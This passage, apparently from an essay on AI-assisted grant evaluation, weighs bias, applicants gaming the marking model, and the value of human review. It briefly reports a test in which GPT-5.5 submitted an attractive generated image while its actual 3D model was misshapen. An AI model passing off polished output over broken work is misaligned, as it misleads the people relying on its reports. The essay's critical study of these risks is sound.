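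Some participants in the environmental round believed presentation already mattered too much. One complained that the process often favoured people "more experienced in framing their work in technical or metrics-heavy language" over those doing useful work on the ground. Another asked for equal treatment for projects that chose not to use AI. A reader of the retrospective worried that models trained mostly on Western material would undervalue farming projects in Africa. None of these complaints included a comparison of scores, so they don't show how large the risks are.

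To help less experienced applicants, the organisers had published templates and a guide to using AI for reports, so an AI might be marking reports that an AI had helped to write. That could favour the people who used AI most, especially if the marking model gave higher scores to writing that resembled its own. An applicant could then gain by finding out which model it was and having it write the report. Models may also not be good enough to do such work unsupervised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Marking grant applications is a different job, but the result supports having people review the scores.

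A polished report can also hide poor work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a task in which GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. The Center built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but the Center still concludes that human judges are necessary. Grant evaluators usually have less evidence, because they read about a project's results instead of inspecting them.

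The organisers' main defences are human review and using more than one model. Bryant and Aiyeloja compared the two models' reports to reduce bias from either one, which helps only where the models have different biases. Deep Funding has jurors look at a project's code rather than its reputation, which makes polished writing less useful. But Mehta and the other organisers admit that this approach penalised a project that had split its work among three repositories, none of which was good enough to qualify alone.

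Gasquez's more basic objection is that nobody has defined success. Deep Funding measures how well models and traders match the jury, but has no process for checking whether the jury's shares were right. Gasquez also asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects according to the jurors' comparisons. Yeung and colleagues answer that the market reduces noise and reaches projects the jury has no time to assess. The organisers could test this by withholding some comparisons made by a larger, independent jury and checking whether the market predicts them better than the original jurors' answers do.

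Testing AI rankings for bias could be cheap. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social research, compared AI rankings of applicants with its own decisions. Its paper *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that the AI ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, while the usual process cost about $3,000. At that price, a funder could have every application rewritten in plainer language, rerun the evaluation and see whose score changed.
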